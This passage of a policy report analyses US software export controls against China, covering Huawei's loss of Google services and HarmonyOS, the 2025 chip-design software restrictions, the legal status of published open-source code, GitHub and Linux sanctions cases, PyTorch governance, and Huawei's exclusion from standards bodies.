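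Huawei's shipments fell 81.6 percent to 35 million in 2021, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81%*, partly because it had sold its Honor brand for more than $15 billion. Honor shipped 39.8 million phones that year under its new owners, who could use Google's apps again. Including those phones, the fall was about 61 percent. Revenue from Huawei's consumer business dropped 49.6 percent in 2021 and another 11.9 percent in 2022, according to *The United States–China 'tech war'* (2024), which comes to 56 percent over the two years. The chip control caused most of that damage, so these figures don't measure the effect of withholding Android alone.

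Customers outside China who left Huawei stayed on Google's Android, so the American ecosystem there lost a manufacturer but kept most of the users. Xiaomi, a Chinese rival that still had Google's services, raised its shipments in Europe, the Middle East and Africa by 66 percent in 2020, and Samsung stayed in first place.

### HarmonyOS

Huawei presented its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019. The company had talked of a "Plan B" before the listing, so the ban sped up a project that already existed in some form. Few people expected much of HarmonyOS. A second Fortune (2019) article pointed out that several challengers to Android had failed, including Microsoft, which had far more experience with operating systems.

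For the first five years, Huawei built on Android's open code, which let it avoid the lack of apps that had defeated Microsoft. In October 2024 it released its first "native" version, HarmonyOS 5, which has its own kernel and programming language and no Android code.

| Date | Devices on the native versions | Registered developers | Apps and services |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024, before release | None on sale | 2.54 million | 1,500 native apps |
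| End of 2025 | 36 million | 10 million | 350,000 |
| 24 November 2026 | 100 million | 12 million | 460,000 |
| Early December 2026 | 103 million | 12 million | 460,000 |

All these figures come from Huawei, as reported in Capital FM's *900m+ devices now run on HarmonyOS* (2024), TechNode (2026), El Español's *El sistema operativo de Huawei, HarmonyOS, supera los 100 millones de dispositivos* (2026) and Heute's *Huawei-Betriebssystem knackt die 100-Millionen-Marke*. They cover phones, tablets and PCs. Huawei has also announced much larger totals, such as 900 million devices in June 2024, but those include household appliances and other companies' products.

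The device count is probably the most informative of the three figures. "Apps and services" includes small programs that run without installation. In August 2026, just over 100,000 of the more than 400,000 apps and services were native apps, according to GSMinfo's *Huawei готовит HarmonyOS к глобальному запуску*. That makes more than a hundred registered developers for every native app, so most registrations can't belong to anyone who has published one.

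Chinese state media present the result as a victory over sanctions. Global Times' *Huawei's HarmonyOS powers more than 100 million devices* calls the growth one of the fastest on record for a new operating system. El Español quotes Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology alliance, as saying that the blockade failed to stop Huawei and led China to invest more in operating systems and chips. Huawei has recovered at home. In the third quarter of 2026 it led the Chinese market with a 21.1 percent share, and its shipments rose 17.3 percent while the market shrank 15.4 percent, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Smartphone Shipments Decline YoY in Q3*. Its total revenue in 2025 was 880.9 billion yuan, about 1 percent below its 2020 record, according to The Standard's *Huawei posts 22 percent growth in annual revenue*.

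But the recovery was slow and took a great deal of labour. The native system reached 100 million devices in the 25 months from October 2024, but that was seven and a half years after the listing. Huawei marked the occasion by honouring 61,987 employees and 9,356 outside development partners who had worked on the system, Heute reports. Few companies could assign that many people to replacing one supplier. Huawei has also not regained its old position. It shipped 12.2 million phones in China in the third quarter of 2026, as Dünya's *Çin'de telefon pazarı yüzde 15 daraldı* reports, and Honor shipped about 7.5 million. Together that is less than half of the 41.5 million they shipped as one company in the same quarter of 2019. The market shrank over that period, but their combined share of it also fell, from 42 percent to 34 percent.

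HarmonyOS has barely begun to expand outside China, and only about 17,000 of its 460,000 apps and services (less than 4 percent) are available abroad. According to ENTER.CO's *HarmonyOS*, Huawei's phones outside China still use an older system, EMUI, and the company has announced only pilot projects in unnamed countries. Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has said that the real measure of success will be whether the system can win a notable place in the world market. To do that, it needs foreign banks, social networks and transport services to rewrite their apps for a system that almost none of their customers use.

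The ban succeeded if its purpose was to weaken Huawei in third countries, where the company still has no full replacement for Google's services seven years later. But it also led to a third operating system, with a secure home market and an owner that intends to export it. How serious a drawback that becomes depends on the pilots. If the purpose was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American software, the ban failed, though they depended little on Google to begin with. Chinese phone users had long lived without Google's services, and Chinese app developers' customers were mostly at home. The switching model predicts that a ban will have lasting effects under these conditions. HarmonyOS is therefore weak evidence about the effects of withholding software that Chinese companies use every day and can't easily replace.

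### Chip-design software from May to July 2025

Chip-design software is a better test of that. Engineers use this software, known as electronic design automation (EDA), to lay out a chip's circuits, often with billions of transistors, and check them before manufacturing. Three vendors, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, held more than 70 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Siemens is German but runs its EDA business from Texas. The other vendors include Chinese companies such as Empyrean, whose tools can do some of the work but are much less versatile than the three leaders' tools.

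The restriction grew out of a trade dispute. On 4 April 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. On 12 May China and the United States announced a 90-day pause in most of their new tariffs, but their statement left out export controls, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US And China Agree To "Framework" Addressing Export Control Issues* (2025).

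BIS then used is-informed letters to require licences for sales to China. The letters to Cadence and Siemens were dated 23 May. Synopsys received one on 29 May, shortly after publishing its quarterly results, and withdrew its financial forecasts for the year the same day, according to Synopsys (2025). The Siemens letter covered software and technology in classes 3D991 and 3E991, low-level categories whose items vendors could normally sell to civilian customers in China without a licence.

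The vendors evidently withdrew access as well as stopping new sales. When the restriction ended, Cadence told investors it was "restoring access" for affected customers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). Hemmelgarn (2025) announced in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* that Siemens had restored full access and resumed sales and support.

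BIS lifted the restriction on 2 July, 40 days after the first letters and 34 days after the one to Synopsys. It did so as part of a framework agreement reached on 24 June, under which China would ease the supply of rare earths and the United States would remove some of its recent countermeasures. BIS kept other measures in place, including its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips.

This case proves very little about denial, because forty days is short compared with the time it takes to design a chip, and a customer whose key had not expired could in principle have kept using the version it had. The restriction may have worked better as leverage. China did ease the supply of rare earths, but BIS had also restricted other things at the same time, including aircraft equipment and some shipments by an American pipeline company, and nobody can say how much each restriction contributed. Software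 suits this use because BIS can impose and lift a restriction by letter, and a vendor can restore a customer's access without making or shipping anything.

Chinese chip designers also learned that a letter to each of three companies could cut them off from most of the market. Buyers who think this could happen again have a reason to try a Chinese tool on their next project, even if it is worse. President Trump gave them another reason within four months.

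### The threat to control "any and all critical software"

On 9 October 2025 China announced much broader rare-earth rules that would require companies to get its approval before exporting any product containing more than 0.1 percent of certain Chinese rare earths, according to Tom's Hardware. The next day Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on China and export controls on "any and all critical software", both starting on 1 November, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Announces Additional 100% China Tariff, Tech Controls* (2025).

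He did not define critical software. Alper, Martina and colleagues report in *US considers broad software curbs on China in retaliation to rare earth* that officials considered restricting worldwide shipments to China of goods that contained American software or were made with it, from laptops to jet engines. "Everything imaginable is made with US software," one source told them. Emily Kilcrease, a former trade official now at the Center for a New American Security, thought the plan would be extraordinarily difficult to carry out and would hurt American industry.

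Bloomberg's *US Considers Broad Software Curbs on China, White House Says* (2025) reports that a White House official confirmed the administration was weighing software restrictions, and that the model was the curbs imposed on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. The drafters could have copied from the EAR, which already require a licence to send many types of software to Russia or Belarus, including some that have no special classification code, as Galbraith and Weinberg note. But American vendors have far more business to lose in China, so the exact scope of the rule would matter more.

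"Critical" is not a category in the EAR, so BIS would have had to define it by function, by classification number or by user. A definition by function might cover software for chip design and industrial control but exclude games. BIS would still have had to decide how to treat general-purpose products such as databases and operating systems, which a weapons laboratory and a supermarket can use in the same way.

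The rule would also have had to specify how far down the supply chain it applied, such as whether controls on a design program extended to a machine that a German company designed with it. BIS has controlled foreign goods before through its foreign direct product rules, but it limits each of them to particular combinations of items, destinations, users and uses. A rule covering everything made with American software would drop most of those limits, and exporters around the world would have to find out which programs their suppliers had used.

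If the rule had left the exclusion for published code alone, a Chinese company could have replaced some proprietary programs with open-source ones. If it had narrowed the exclusion, it would have restricted software that American companies use and help write. BIS would also have had to decide whether a program that runs on the vendor's own servers counts as an export, since it had earlier treated rented computing as a service outside the EAR. The rule would also have had to specify whether existing copies could keep receiving security patches, for how long, and whether it applied to the Chinese factories of American and allied companies.

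BIS never answered these questions in a published rule, because another deal ended the threat. Under the deal, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) of 1 November, China suspended its October controls on rare earths. The United States suspended for one year its Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to affiliates of some listed organisations. Washington also dropped its plan for the 100 percent tariff, the South China Morning Post reported. The fact sheet does not mention software. BIS has since extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule until 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

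In a letter published by the Office of Senator Wyden (2025), some senators criticized the exchange, accusing Trump of having turned export controls into "a chip to bargain away" and of getting very little in return. Their complaint concerned the Affiliates Rule, which already existed; dropping the software threat was a smaller concession because nobody had written that rule.

### When withholding works and when it builds a competitor

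Withholding Google's software worked against Huawei abroad because customers there wanted something only Google could supply. Huawei itself could do without the Play Store and write a substitute, but it could not make foreign customers want the substitute. Designers of such controls should therefore consider the target company's customers. Withholding works best against a company whose foreign customers insist on the missing product. A company that sells mainly at home is much less exposed, and about 70 percent of Huawei's revenue now comes from China, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei FY2025*.

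The number and location of suppliers also matter. BIS needed to send letters to only three companies, all under its authority, to reach most of the Chinese market for chip-design software. If there had been a fourth vendor of similar quality in a country unwilling to cooperate, the main effect of the letters would have been to move customers to that vendor.

Installed copies of software lose their value at different rates. Chip-design software ages quickly because it has to match the manufacturing process of the factory that will make the chip. A designer who moves to a new process needs new files and often a new version of the software. A word processor from 2019, by contrast, is still usable. CUDA falls somewhere between the two, since it has a single supplier but developers have copies on their own machines.

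Huawei had nearly everything a company needs to replace banned software with its own. It had a large home market where Google's services were already unavailable, open code to build on while it wrote its own, the money to keep tens of thousands of people on the project, and several years to finish. A Chinese maker of chip-design tools has the home market, and probably the state's support, but much less to build on. A long ban on sales to China by the three biggest toolmakers would probably hurt Chinese chip designers more than the loss of Google hurt Huawei at home, and for longer. It would also bring the Chinese toolmaker customers who now prefer Synopsys.

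The length of a ban should depend on its purpose. A government that wants to bargain needs a restriction that does serious harm within weeks and is easy to lift, and it should use one rarely because a chokepoint weakens with use. If the aim is instead to deny access, the government has to keep the restriction in place for years and accept that a competitor may emerge as a result. In 2025 the United States imposed a software restriction, withdrew it after 40 days and threatened a far larger one three months later. This gave Chinese buyers good reason to look for substitutes without denying them the software for long.

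## Restricting open-source frameworks and code hosting

The letters used to cut off chip-design software in 2025 would not work on PyTorch, because it needs no licence key and its code is public, which puts it outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A government can still restrict collaboration on the code, for instance by limiting who may hold a paid account on the site that hosts it or who may help maintain it.

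### The published exclusion

Under the current text of eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software is "published", and so outside the EAR, once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough, and so is selling subscriptions to anyone who wants one. The test depends on how the owner releases the code, not on what the code can do, so a school exercise and a library for training the largest models both qualify if released this way.

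The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* (2020) applies the exclusion to source code, compiled programs, specifications and hardware design files. It says that ending the exclusion would be "a major shift in existing policy", and notes that European Union law has a similar one. Chinese law has no equivalent. According to inno3's *Open and controlled* (2026), a French overview, neither China's 2020 export law nor its 2024 regulations mention public availability, and China's list of restricted technologies includes AI. A Chinese engineer's ability to contribute to PyTorch may therefore depend more on Beijing's tolerance than on Washington's.

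The exclusion covers only the public version of the software. If an engineer at Meta emails an unreleased branch of PyTorch to an engineer at Huawei, Meta has exported software to a company on the Entity List and needs a licence. If Meta posts the same files publicly first, it can send Huawei the link without a licence. The rule therefore restricts only software that a company chooses not to publish.

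BIS has made two exceptions to its exclusion for published software, one for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm and one for some encryption software. Both show that BIS can bring published software back under control by adding a paragraph to its rules. But the firearm paragraph describes a file with one dangerous use, and nobody has proposed an equally narrow description of what is dangerous in a general-purpose framework.

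### Encryption and the speech cases

The encryption exception is what remains of a much stricter system. In the early 1990s the State Department treated most encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department told him he needed one for the source code, for a set of instructions in English and, at first, for his academic paper. He sued in 1995.

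The next year President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which did not give encryption software its usual exemption for published software. Putting encryption code on a website that foreigners could open now counted as an export, but printing the same code in a book did not. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, had already taken advantage of this distinction by having MIT Press publish his source code as a book.

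In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that the new encryption export rules were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The majority reasoned that source code is expression because programmers write it for other people to read. It objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, that an application could sit with the President indefinitely, and that no court could review the outcome.

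According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew its ruling in Bernstein's favor so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. In 2003, the trial judge dismissed the rest of the case because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

The second case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), did leave a precedent. Peter Junger wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show his students how computers work. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion, the trial court had found that source code was not expressive enough for First Amendment protection. The AAUP, an association of university professors that supported Junger, reports that the appeal judges unanimously disagreed in April 2000. But the Sixth Circuit then sent the case back for the lower court to examine the amended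 rules, and never decided whether the licensing itself was lawful.

inno3 credits the two cases with forcing the government to exempt published encryption code. That is at best half right, since the Sixth Circuit's opinion already refers to the "recent amendments". The pending Bernstein rehearing may have hurried the government along, as did years of complaints from software companies.

If BIS required a licence to publish framework code, a court would probably accept that the source code is speech. It is harder to predict whether the court would strike the rule down, because several of the Ninth Circuit's objections concerned procedure, and BIS could meet them with clear criteria, deadlines and a right to judicial review. Compiled programs also have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code, because people do not read them.

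BIS came to doubt the value of controlling public code. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) removed compiled mass-market encryption programs from the EAR once they were public. The agency reasoned that removing them "will have no effect on export control policy" because anyone can download them anyway (quoted in Visual Compliance's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software*, 2011). Encryption source code must still meet some conditions. The Linux Foundation advises that a project may need to take one extra step if it contains non-standard cryptography.

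### What the encryption controls did to products

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, studied the controls for two years and reported in 1996. In a statement that Gillogly (1996) reposted to a mailing list, the committee said the controls also limited what Americans could buy. Software companies were reluctant to build separate products for home and abroad, so the products they sold at home tended to follow the export limits too.

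The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recommended relaxing export controls on cryptography without abolishing them. Products using DES, a standard cipher with a 56-bit key, would be easy to export, and the threshold would rise as technology improved. The report also warned that foreign companies would fill the gap if American ones could not meet demand, as Tech Monitor reported at the time. But it added that lifting the controls would not by itself guarantee American companies a market abroad, and it accepted that the controls helped American intelligence agencies gather information.

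The point about single versions also applies to frameworks, probably more strongly. PyTorch has one official public version, and people in many countries work on it. If BIS barred foreigners from some feature, the maintainers would have to withhold it from Americans too or run a second, closed project.

The argument that encryption export controls had some benefit applies less well to AI frameworks. Regulators could set a permitted key length with a fair idea of whether it preserved the ability to break the cipher, but frameworks have no comparable number. A foreign competitor in 1996 also still had to write its own encryption product, whereas a competitor to PyTorch can start with all of PyTorch.

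### What a government can still restrict

Most of the remaining powers come from financial sanctions, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers separately from the EAR. OFAC's SDN List names people and organisations with whom Americans are barred from almost all dealings. Sanctions also apply to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, and to some entire territories. The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) stresses that the SDN List and the Entity List are separate. A company on the Entity List, such as Huawei, is not under OFAC sanctions unless OFAC has also listed it.

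Most sanctions rules have no general exemption for public software. They usually exempt "informational materials", which seems to include existing source code but not help with writing it. The Linux Foundation therefore advises developers that they can accept an unsolicited patch from a sanctioned company's engineer, alter it and use it. It advises against discussing improvements to the patch with that engineer, because the discussion could count as a service. OFAC has issued no clear guidance on open source, so this advice is only a cautious legal interpretation.

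| What the government restricts | Usual legal basis | What the excluded developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Private and paid accounts on a hosting site | OFAC sanctions | Public code, often on the same site |
| Paid support and cloud services | OFAC sanctions | The code and its public documentation |
| A role as maintainer | OFAC sanctions | The right to copy, use and alter the code, and to send patches unasked |
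| Membership of a foundation | OFAC sanctions, or the foundation's own decision | The code, and usually the right to propose changes |
| Private technical exchange | EAR | Everything the project has published |

Companies often go further than the law clearly demands. *In War and Peace* (Kula and Treude, 2022) reports that the database company MongoDB stopped selling software and cloud services in Russia and Belarus after Russia invaded Ukraine, apparently because it counted a subscription as a sale.

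### GitHub's restrictions of 2019

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the main site where developers store code and work on it together. In July 2019 it told Anatoliy Kashkin, a 21-year-old Russian living in Crimea, that it had restricted his account because of US trade controls. According to Techdirt's *What Happens When The US Government Tries To Take On The Open*, GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, said the company had to limit private repositories and paid accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea. Public repositories stayed open to everyone.

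Under its published policy, GitHub determines a user's location from evidence such as IP addresses and payment history, not nationality. Restricted users cannot download or delete the contents of a private repository. Those with free individual accounts can make the repository public, but they cannot undo this, so it is a poor option for a company whose main asset is its private code.

GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (5 January 2021) announced that the US government had licensed the company to offer all its services in Iran, including paid and private ones. GitHub later restored the same services in Syria after Washington relaxed its sanctions. It still offers only limited services in Crimea and the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk, and none in North Korea.

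*The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) is the best attempt to measure the effect. It uses yearly activity counts for about 156,000 users in eight countries and regions, and looks more closely at 5,743 Iranians who had joined before the restrictions could have deterred them. About 34 percent of these Iranians stopped contributing while the restrictions lasted, and almost 96 percent of those who stopped came back afterwards.

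The second figure is close to worthless. To keep only active users, the researchers dropped everyone without a contribution in 2022, a year after the licence. This excluded Iranians who quit in 2019 and never returned, so nearly everyone left in the sample had to count as having returned. For the same reason, the estimate that 34 percent stopped is probably too low. Fan and colleagues describe the other two thirds as having found a way around the restrictions, but many may have kept using public repositories, which was allowed.

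Their comparison between countries is a little more informative. On their measure of growth in activity, Iran scored 260 percent in 2020, while Russia, Greece, Kenya and Hong Kong, which GitHub had not restricted, scored between 349 and 509 percent. In 2021, with the licence in force, Iran rose to 690 percent, near the top of the range for the other four. That looks like a recovery, but Iran had also trailed all four in 2018, before the restrictions, so some of the gap must have had other causes.

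Restrictions can also harm people they aren't aimed at. When GitHub suspended some Russian accounts in 2022, the users' past contributions disappeared too, including comments and proposed changes in other people's projects. Library maintainers elsewhere got no warning. Kula and Treude report that GitHub later restored the material.

Chinese developers facing a similar restriction would already have an alternative. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) describes Gitee, a Chinese hosting site supported by prominent local companies. It warns that storing code separately would lead developers to repeat one another's work, and that censorship could remove projects from Gitee. The risk of censorship gives Chinese developers a reason to prefer GitHub while they can still use it.

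### The Linux maintainers

In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, removed 11 Russians from the list of maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. He cited "various compliance requirements" and wrote that the developers could return if they provided sufficient documentation. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the decision and attributed the criticism to Russian "troll factories", according to The Record's *Linux creator approves de-listing of several kernel maintainers associated with Russia*.

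Days later, another maintainer, James Bottomley, explained the decision by publishing the legal advice, which It's FOSS reproduces. It says that if your employer is on the SDN List, or is owned or controlled by a company on it, "you cannot be in the MAINTAINERS file". heise online's *Dismissed Linux maintainers* reports that he also apologised for the project's handling of the matter and offered to put the developers' names in the credits. Russian developers who could show that they did not work for anyone on the list could return.

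The 11 people removed kept the code and could still send patches, within the limits that the Linux Foundation described three months later, but Linux lost some of their goodwill. Serge Semin, one of the 11, wrote in *Official statement regarding recent Greg’ commit 6e90b675cf942e from Serge Semin* that "my motivation to do that as a volunteer has simply vanished", though he allowed that he might contribute commercially in future.

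Nobody appears to have measured how the removals affected the kernel or Russian industry, but eleven people is too few to matter much to either. An earlier refusal is more relevant to AI chips. In 2023 Linux developers declined networking patches from an employee of Baikal Electronics, a sanctioned Russian chip designer, because they did not feel comfortable accepting work related to its hardware. The Linux Foundation's later guidance addresses the same problem with the example of a sanctioned company that contributes a driver for its own processor. A driver is the code that lets an operating system or framework use a particular chip. Accepting the driver would probably break the rules even if nobody had asked for it.

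### Who governs PyTorch

Much of what Huawei does in PyTorch for its Ascend chip matches what the imaginary company does for its processor. Unlike that company, Huawei can work openly, because OFAC sanctions do not cover its work in PyTorch.

Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2023 as a premier member. This gave it one seat on the governing board, which sets the foundation's policies, bylaws and overall direction, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *Huawei Joins PyTorch*. Other members include Nvidia, Meta, Google and AMD. In September 2026 Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon joined at the top level, each with one seat on the board and one on the technical advisory council, according to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026). Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, joined a level below.

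These seats carry limited power over the code. The board raises and spends money. The PyTorch Foundation's charter provides for a technical advisory council to coordinate its projects, but according to the foundation's pages, the maintainers define how PyTorch makes technical decisions. A company gains influence over those decisions mainly by employing people whose work the maintainers trust.

If the foundation expelled Huawei, the company would lose its board seat, its vote on the budget and some standing with customers. It would still have the code and could still propose changes, since contributors don't have to be members. More than 250 organisations in China contribute to the foundation's projects, while the announcement names four Chinese members. The EAR don't require an expulsion either, because they don't apply to meetings about budgets and events, and most of the technical work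 is public.

If OFAC put Huawei on the SDN List, the foundation could no longer accept Huawei's fees or keep a membership contract with it. Maintainers would have to stop discussing code with Huawei's engineers, and supporting Ascend would become legally risky. Listing Huawei is the most effective measure available at this layer, but it would also bar Americans from almost all other dealings with Huawei and the companies it owns, which is out of proportion to the aim of restricting a software library.

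A foundation can also move abroad. The organisation behind RISC-V, an open design for processor instructions, moved its base to Switzerland. The PyTorch Foundation's members could also start a successor in another country with the same code.

### What a fork costs

If the maintainers exclude a group completely, the group can copy everything in minutes on the first day and start a fork, a separate version that it maintains itself. The copy runs exactly as before. Problems begin the following week, when the official version, which developers call upstream, receives changes that the fork lacks.

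Because upstream stays public, the group can merge the new changes into its fork. Some will conflict with alterations it has made, for example to support its own chips. Say that upstream accepts 300 changes a week, that checking each takes 0.1 hours, and that resolving a conflict takes another 4. If *c* is the share of changes that conflict,

weekly hours = 300 × (0.1 + 4*c*)

The group could instead ignore upstream changes and write its own replacements. If it wants half of the 300 weekly changes and each takes 20 hours to write, that comes to 3,000 hours of work a week. All these numbers are illustrative.

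| What the fork does | Hours a week | Engineers working 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Merges, with 1% of changes in conflict | 42 | about 1 |
| Merges, with 10% in conflict | 150 | about 4 |
| Merges, with 30% in conflict | 390 | about 10 |
| Writes its own replacements | 3,000 | 75 |

Even if every upstream change caused a conflict, merging would take about 31 engineers, far fewer than 75. A sensible group therefore keeps merging upstream changes, and its fork continues to benefit from work done in America. This work is trivial for Huawei compared with the effort that went into HarmonyOS, but a university laboratory might not manage it.

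The upstream project also loses contributions. If the group used to contribute 15 changes a week, and ten of them were useful to people outside it, replacing those ten would take the remaining developers 200 hours a week, the work of five engineers. On these numbers, the two sides lose similar amounts.

The share in conflict tends to grow as a fork accumulates changes, and the best way to keep it low is to get those changes accepted upstream, where other developers know about the code and can avoid breaking it. In the Linux Foundation announcement, Huawei's Fred Li describes the company's approach as working "upstream first". Excluding Huawei would remove that option, and nobody inside the project would warn that a redesign was about to break Ascend support. The calculation leaves out this effect and the delay before security fixes reach the fork.

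Developers seem to copy more code when controls tighten. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines language-model repositories on GitHub around major US policy events, including the chip controls. Weekly forks per repository rose by 0.143 for repositories associated with China, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States.

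On GitHub, however, "forking" usually means copying a project into one's own account, often to propose a change to the original, so it isn't evidence of a split. Interest in Chinese open-weight models was also growing quickly in the same years. Jin and colleagues report an association, and their result concerns hardware controls, since nobody has yet imposed controls on a framework.

### Whether to restrict frameworks

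Supporters of restriction argue that shared code helps Huawei. Huawei's adapter lets developers run PyTorch code on Ascend chips, which, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026), reduces the biggest single cost of leaving Nvidia. Li wants developers to have the same experience of PyTorch on any chip. If Huawei achieves this, a buyer in Jakarta could choose Ascend without retraining anyone, and engineers at American companies would have helped by reviewing and testing the code. Restriction would make that compatibility more expensive for Huawei.

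It is doubtful how much more a restriction would achieve. Huawei already distributes its PyTorch adapter as an add-on and could maintain it without anyone's agreement. Much of what Chinese chip designers contribute would also be hard to restrict separately. Cambricon, for example, works on making PyTorch independent of any particular chip, which also helps AMD, Google and Amazon compete with Nvidia, so a rule against such work would protect Nvidia from its American rivals.

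Defenders of openness reply that shared code keeps Chinese developers' work visible to Americans. Hoefer (2025), in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, argues that broad controls would reduce visibility into where AI models go and might push other countries to build alternatives outside American influence. From the New World's *AI Software is Soft Power* calls GitHub a lifeline for Chinese developers and argues that the world's software should continue to rely on American technology. Neither offers measurements, and the visibility is limited because companies choose what to contribute. Still, public code shows fairly precisely which PyTorch features work on Ascend, and a private fork would hide that.

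The reply seems stronger, mainly because the one company the restriction would be meant to stop could fork the code so easily. Narrower measures are easier to defend. The EAR already require a licence for sending unpublished code to Huawei, and OFAC can list a particular military laboratory without closing the project to a whole country. These measures would leave PyTorch available to everyone but deny a few organisations the help of the people who know it best.

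## Restricting who takes part in standards bodies

A government that cannot keep public code from a rival might still try to keep the rival's engineers out of the meetings where companies agree on technical specifications. The United States cannot expel Huawei from an international committee, but it can forbid people to share American technology with Huawei there. It did this in 2019, apparently unintentionally, and spent the next five years undoing the effect.

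### How engineers write a standard

Suppose an American company wants its new video compression method in an international standard. At ISO and IEC, which published the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, national members first vote on whether to start a project, and several must promise to send experts. These experts form a working group that writes drafts, and the national members comment on them. When the group has dealt with most of the objections, the draft goes to a ballot in which each country has one vote. If it passes, ISO and IEC publish it. The process commonly takes about three years. In other bodies the members are companies, and industry consortia can move much faster.

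The finished standard is available to anyone, so it normally falls outside the EAR. But engineers also exchange unpublished material before and after the standard's publication. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) gave BIS several examples. Companies connect their prototypes on a test bed to find mistakes in a draft. A maker of Wi-Fi thermostats has to check that they work with another company's router. A government may want technical evidence before it allots radio frequencies to a new system. Working groups also share software that shows how a proposed method would perform.

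Most of this material is low-level technology that could be shared with Huawei without a licence before May 2019. Once Huawei was on the Entity List, sharing any unpublished American technology with it required one. Engineers could not always tell when the restriction applied, because committees of national delegations record each participant's country but not necessarily their employer. One commenter raised this problem, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022).

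### IEEE and Huawei's engineers

IEEE, an engineering society incorporated in New York, publishes journals and writes standards, including those for Wi-Fi. Six days after the listing, IEEE (2019) issued guidance on how its members should deal with listed companies and their staff. Huawei's engineers could still attend open conferences, submit papers and buy publications. But they could not join nonpublic technical discussions or see anyone else's manuscript until IEEE had accepted it, so they could not serve as peer reviewers. IEEE also would not ship them merchandise, such as coffee mugs, from the United States.

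The China Computer Federation, a professional association, quickly said it would suspend ties with IEEE and remove some IEEE journals from its list, and ten Chinese academic societies joined the protest, according to TechNode's *Science publisher IEEE raises ban on Huawei employees after protest* (2019).

IEEE replaced its first guidance on 2 June, 11 days after issuing it, and let Huawei's staff edit and review again. In *A message from the IEEE President*, Moura (2019) told members that IEEE had acted to protect volunteers from legal penalties and had since sought clarification from the US government. In its accompanying answers to questions, IEEE explained that peer review fell within the exclusion for published information. Huawei's engineers still could not join closed technical discussions, but they could join standards meetings that were open to all interested and technically qualified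 people, provided that attendees could take notes and any fee was related to the meeting's cost.

In those 11 days, IEEE had adopted a less cautious reading of the regulation, which BIS had not changed. A restriction on who may talk to whom can therefore have a much wider effect than its text requires, because volunteers who risk a fine or prison will usually avoid the conversation.

### American companies hold back

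Dave and Prentice (2019), in *Some big tech firms cut employees' access to Huawei, muddying 5G rollout*, reported that Intel, Qualcomm, InterDigital and the South Korean carrier LG Uplus had restricted informal conversations with Huawei's staff. An analyst who had attended standards meetings for several years, quoted in Signals Research Group's *5G Standards Group Struggles to Balance Tech with Politics*, observed that engineers settle many contentious points in hallways during coffee breaks. Engineers from Huawei and American companies had stopped doing this with each other.

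Later in June, a group of consortia that included the Ethernet Alliance, the HDMI Forum and the NFC Forum complained in a letter to the government that the listing had created "a serious problem of uncertainty", according to RCR Wireless News' *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions* (2019).

Nobody seems to have counted the American engineers who stayed away or the proposals they withheld. The evidence is mainly press reports and the comments of companies and associations, which had a commercial interest in looser rules. But the reports about named companies appeared within weeks of the listing, before BIS had asked for comments, so the complaints were probably more than lobbying.

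### The exceptions from 2019 to 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tried to solve the problem with its *Temporary General License* (2019), which allowed dealings with Huawei and 68 affiliates "as necessary" to develop 5G standards in a recognised body. Thompson Hine, a law firm, lists IEEE, ISO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) among the recognised bodies. The licence did not cover work on non-5G standards.

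Three months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence but deleted this clause, saying existing rules were sufficient. Under an advisory opinion described in BIS's *Temporary General License* (August 2019), Americans could share public information with Huawei but needed a licence to disclose anything still subject to the EAR. Lawfare's *Standards Bodies Are Under Friendly Fire in the War on Huawei* argues that the listing and the opinion left American engineers unsure whether they could take part at all. BIS's 2024 account of these events mentioned the extension but not the deletion.

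In June 2020 BIS issued the first of three interim rules.

| Measure | What could be released | To whom | Main conditions |
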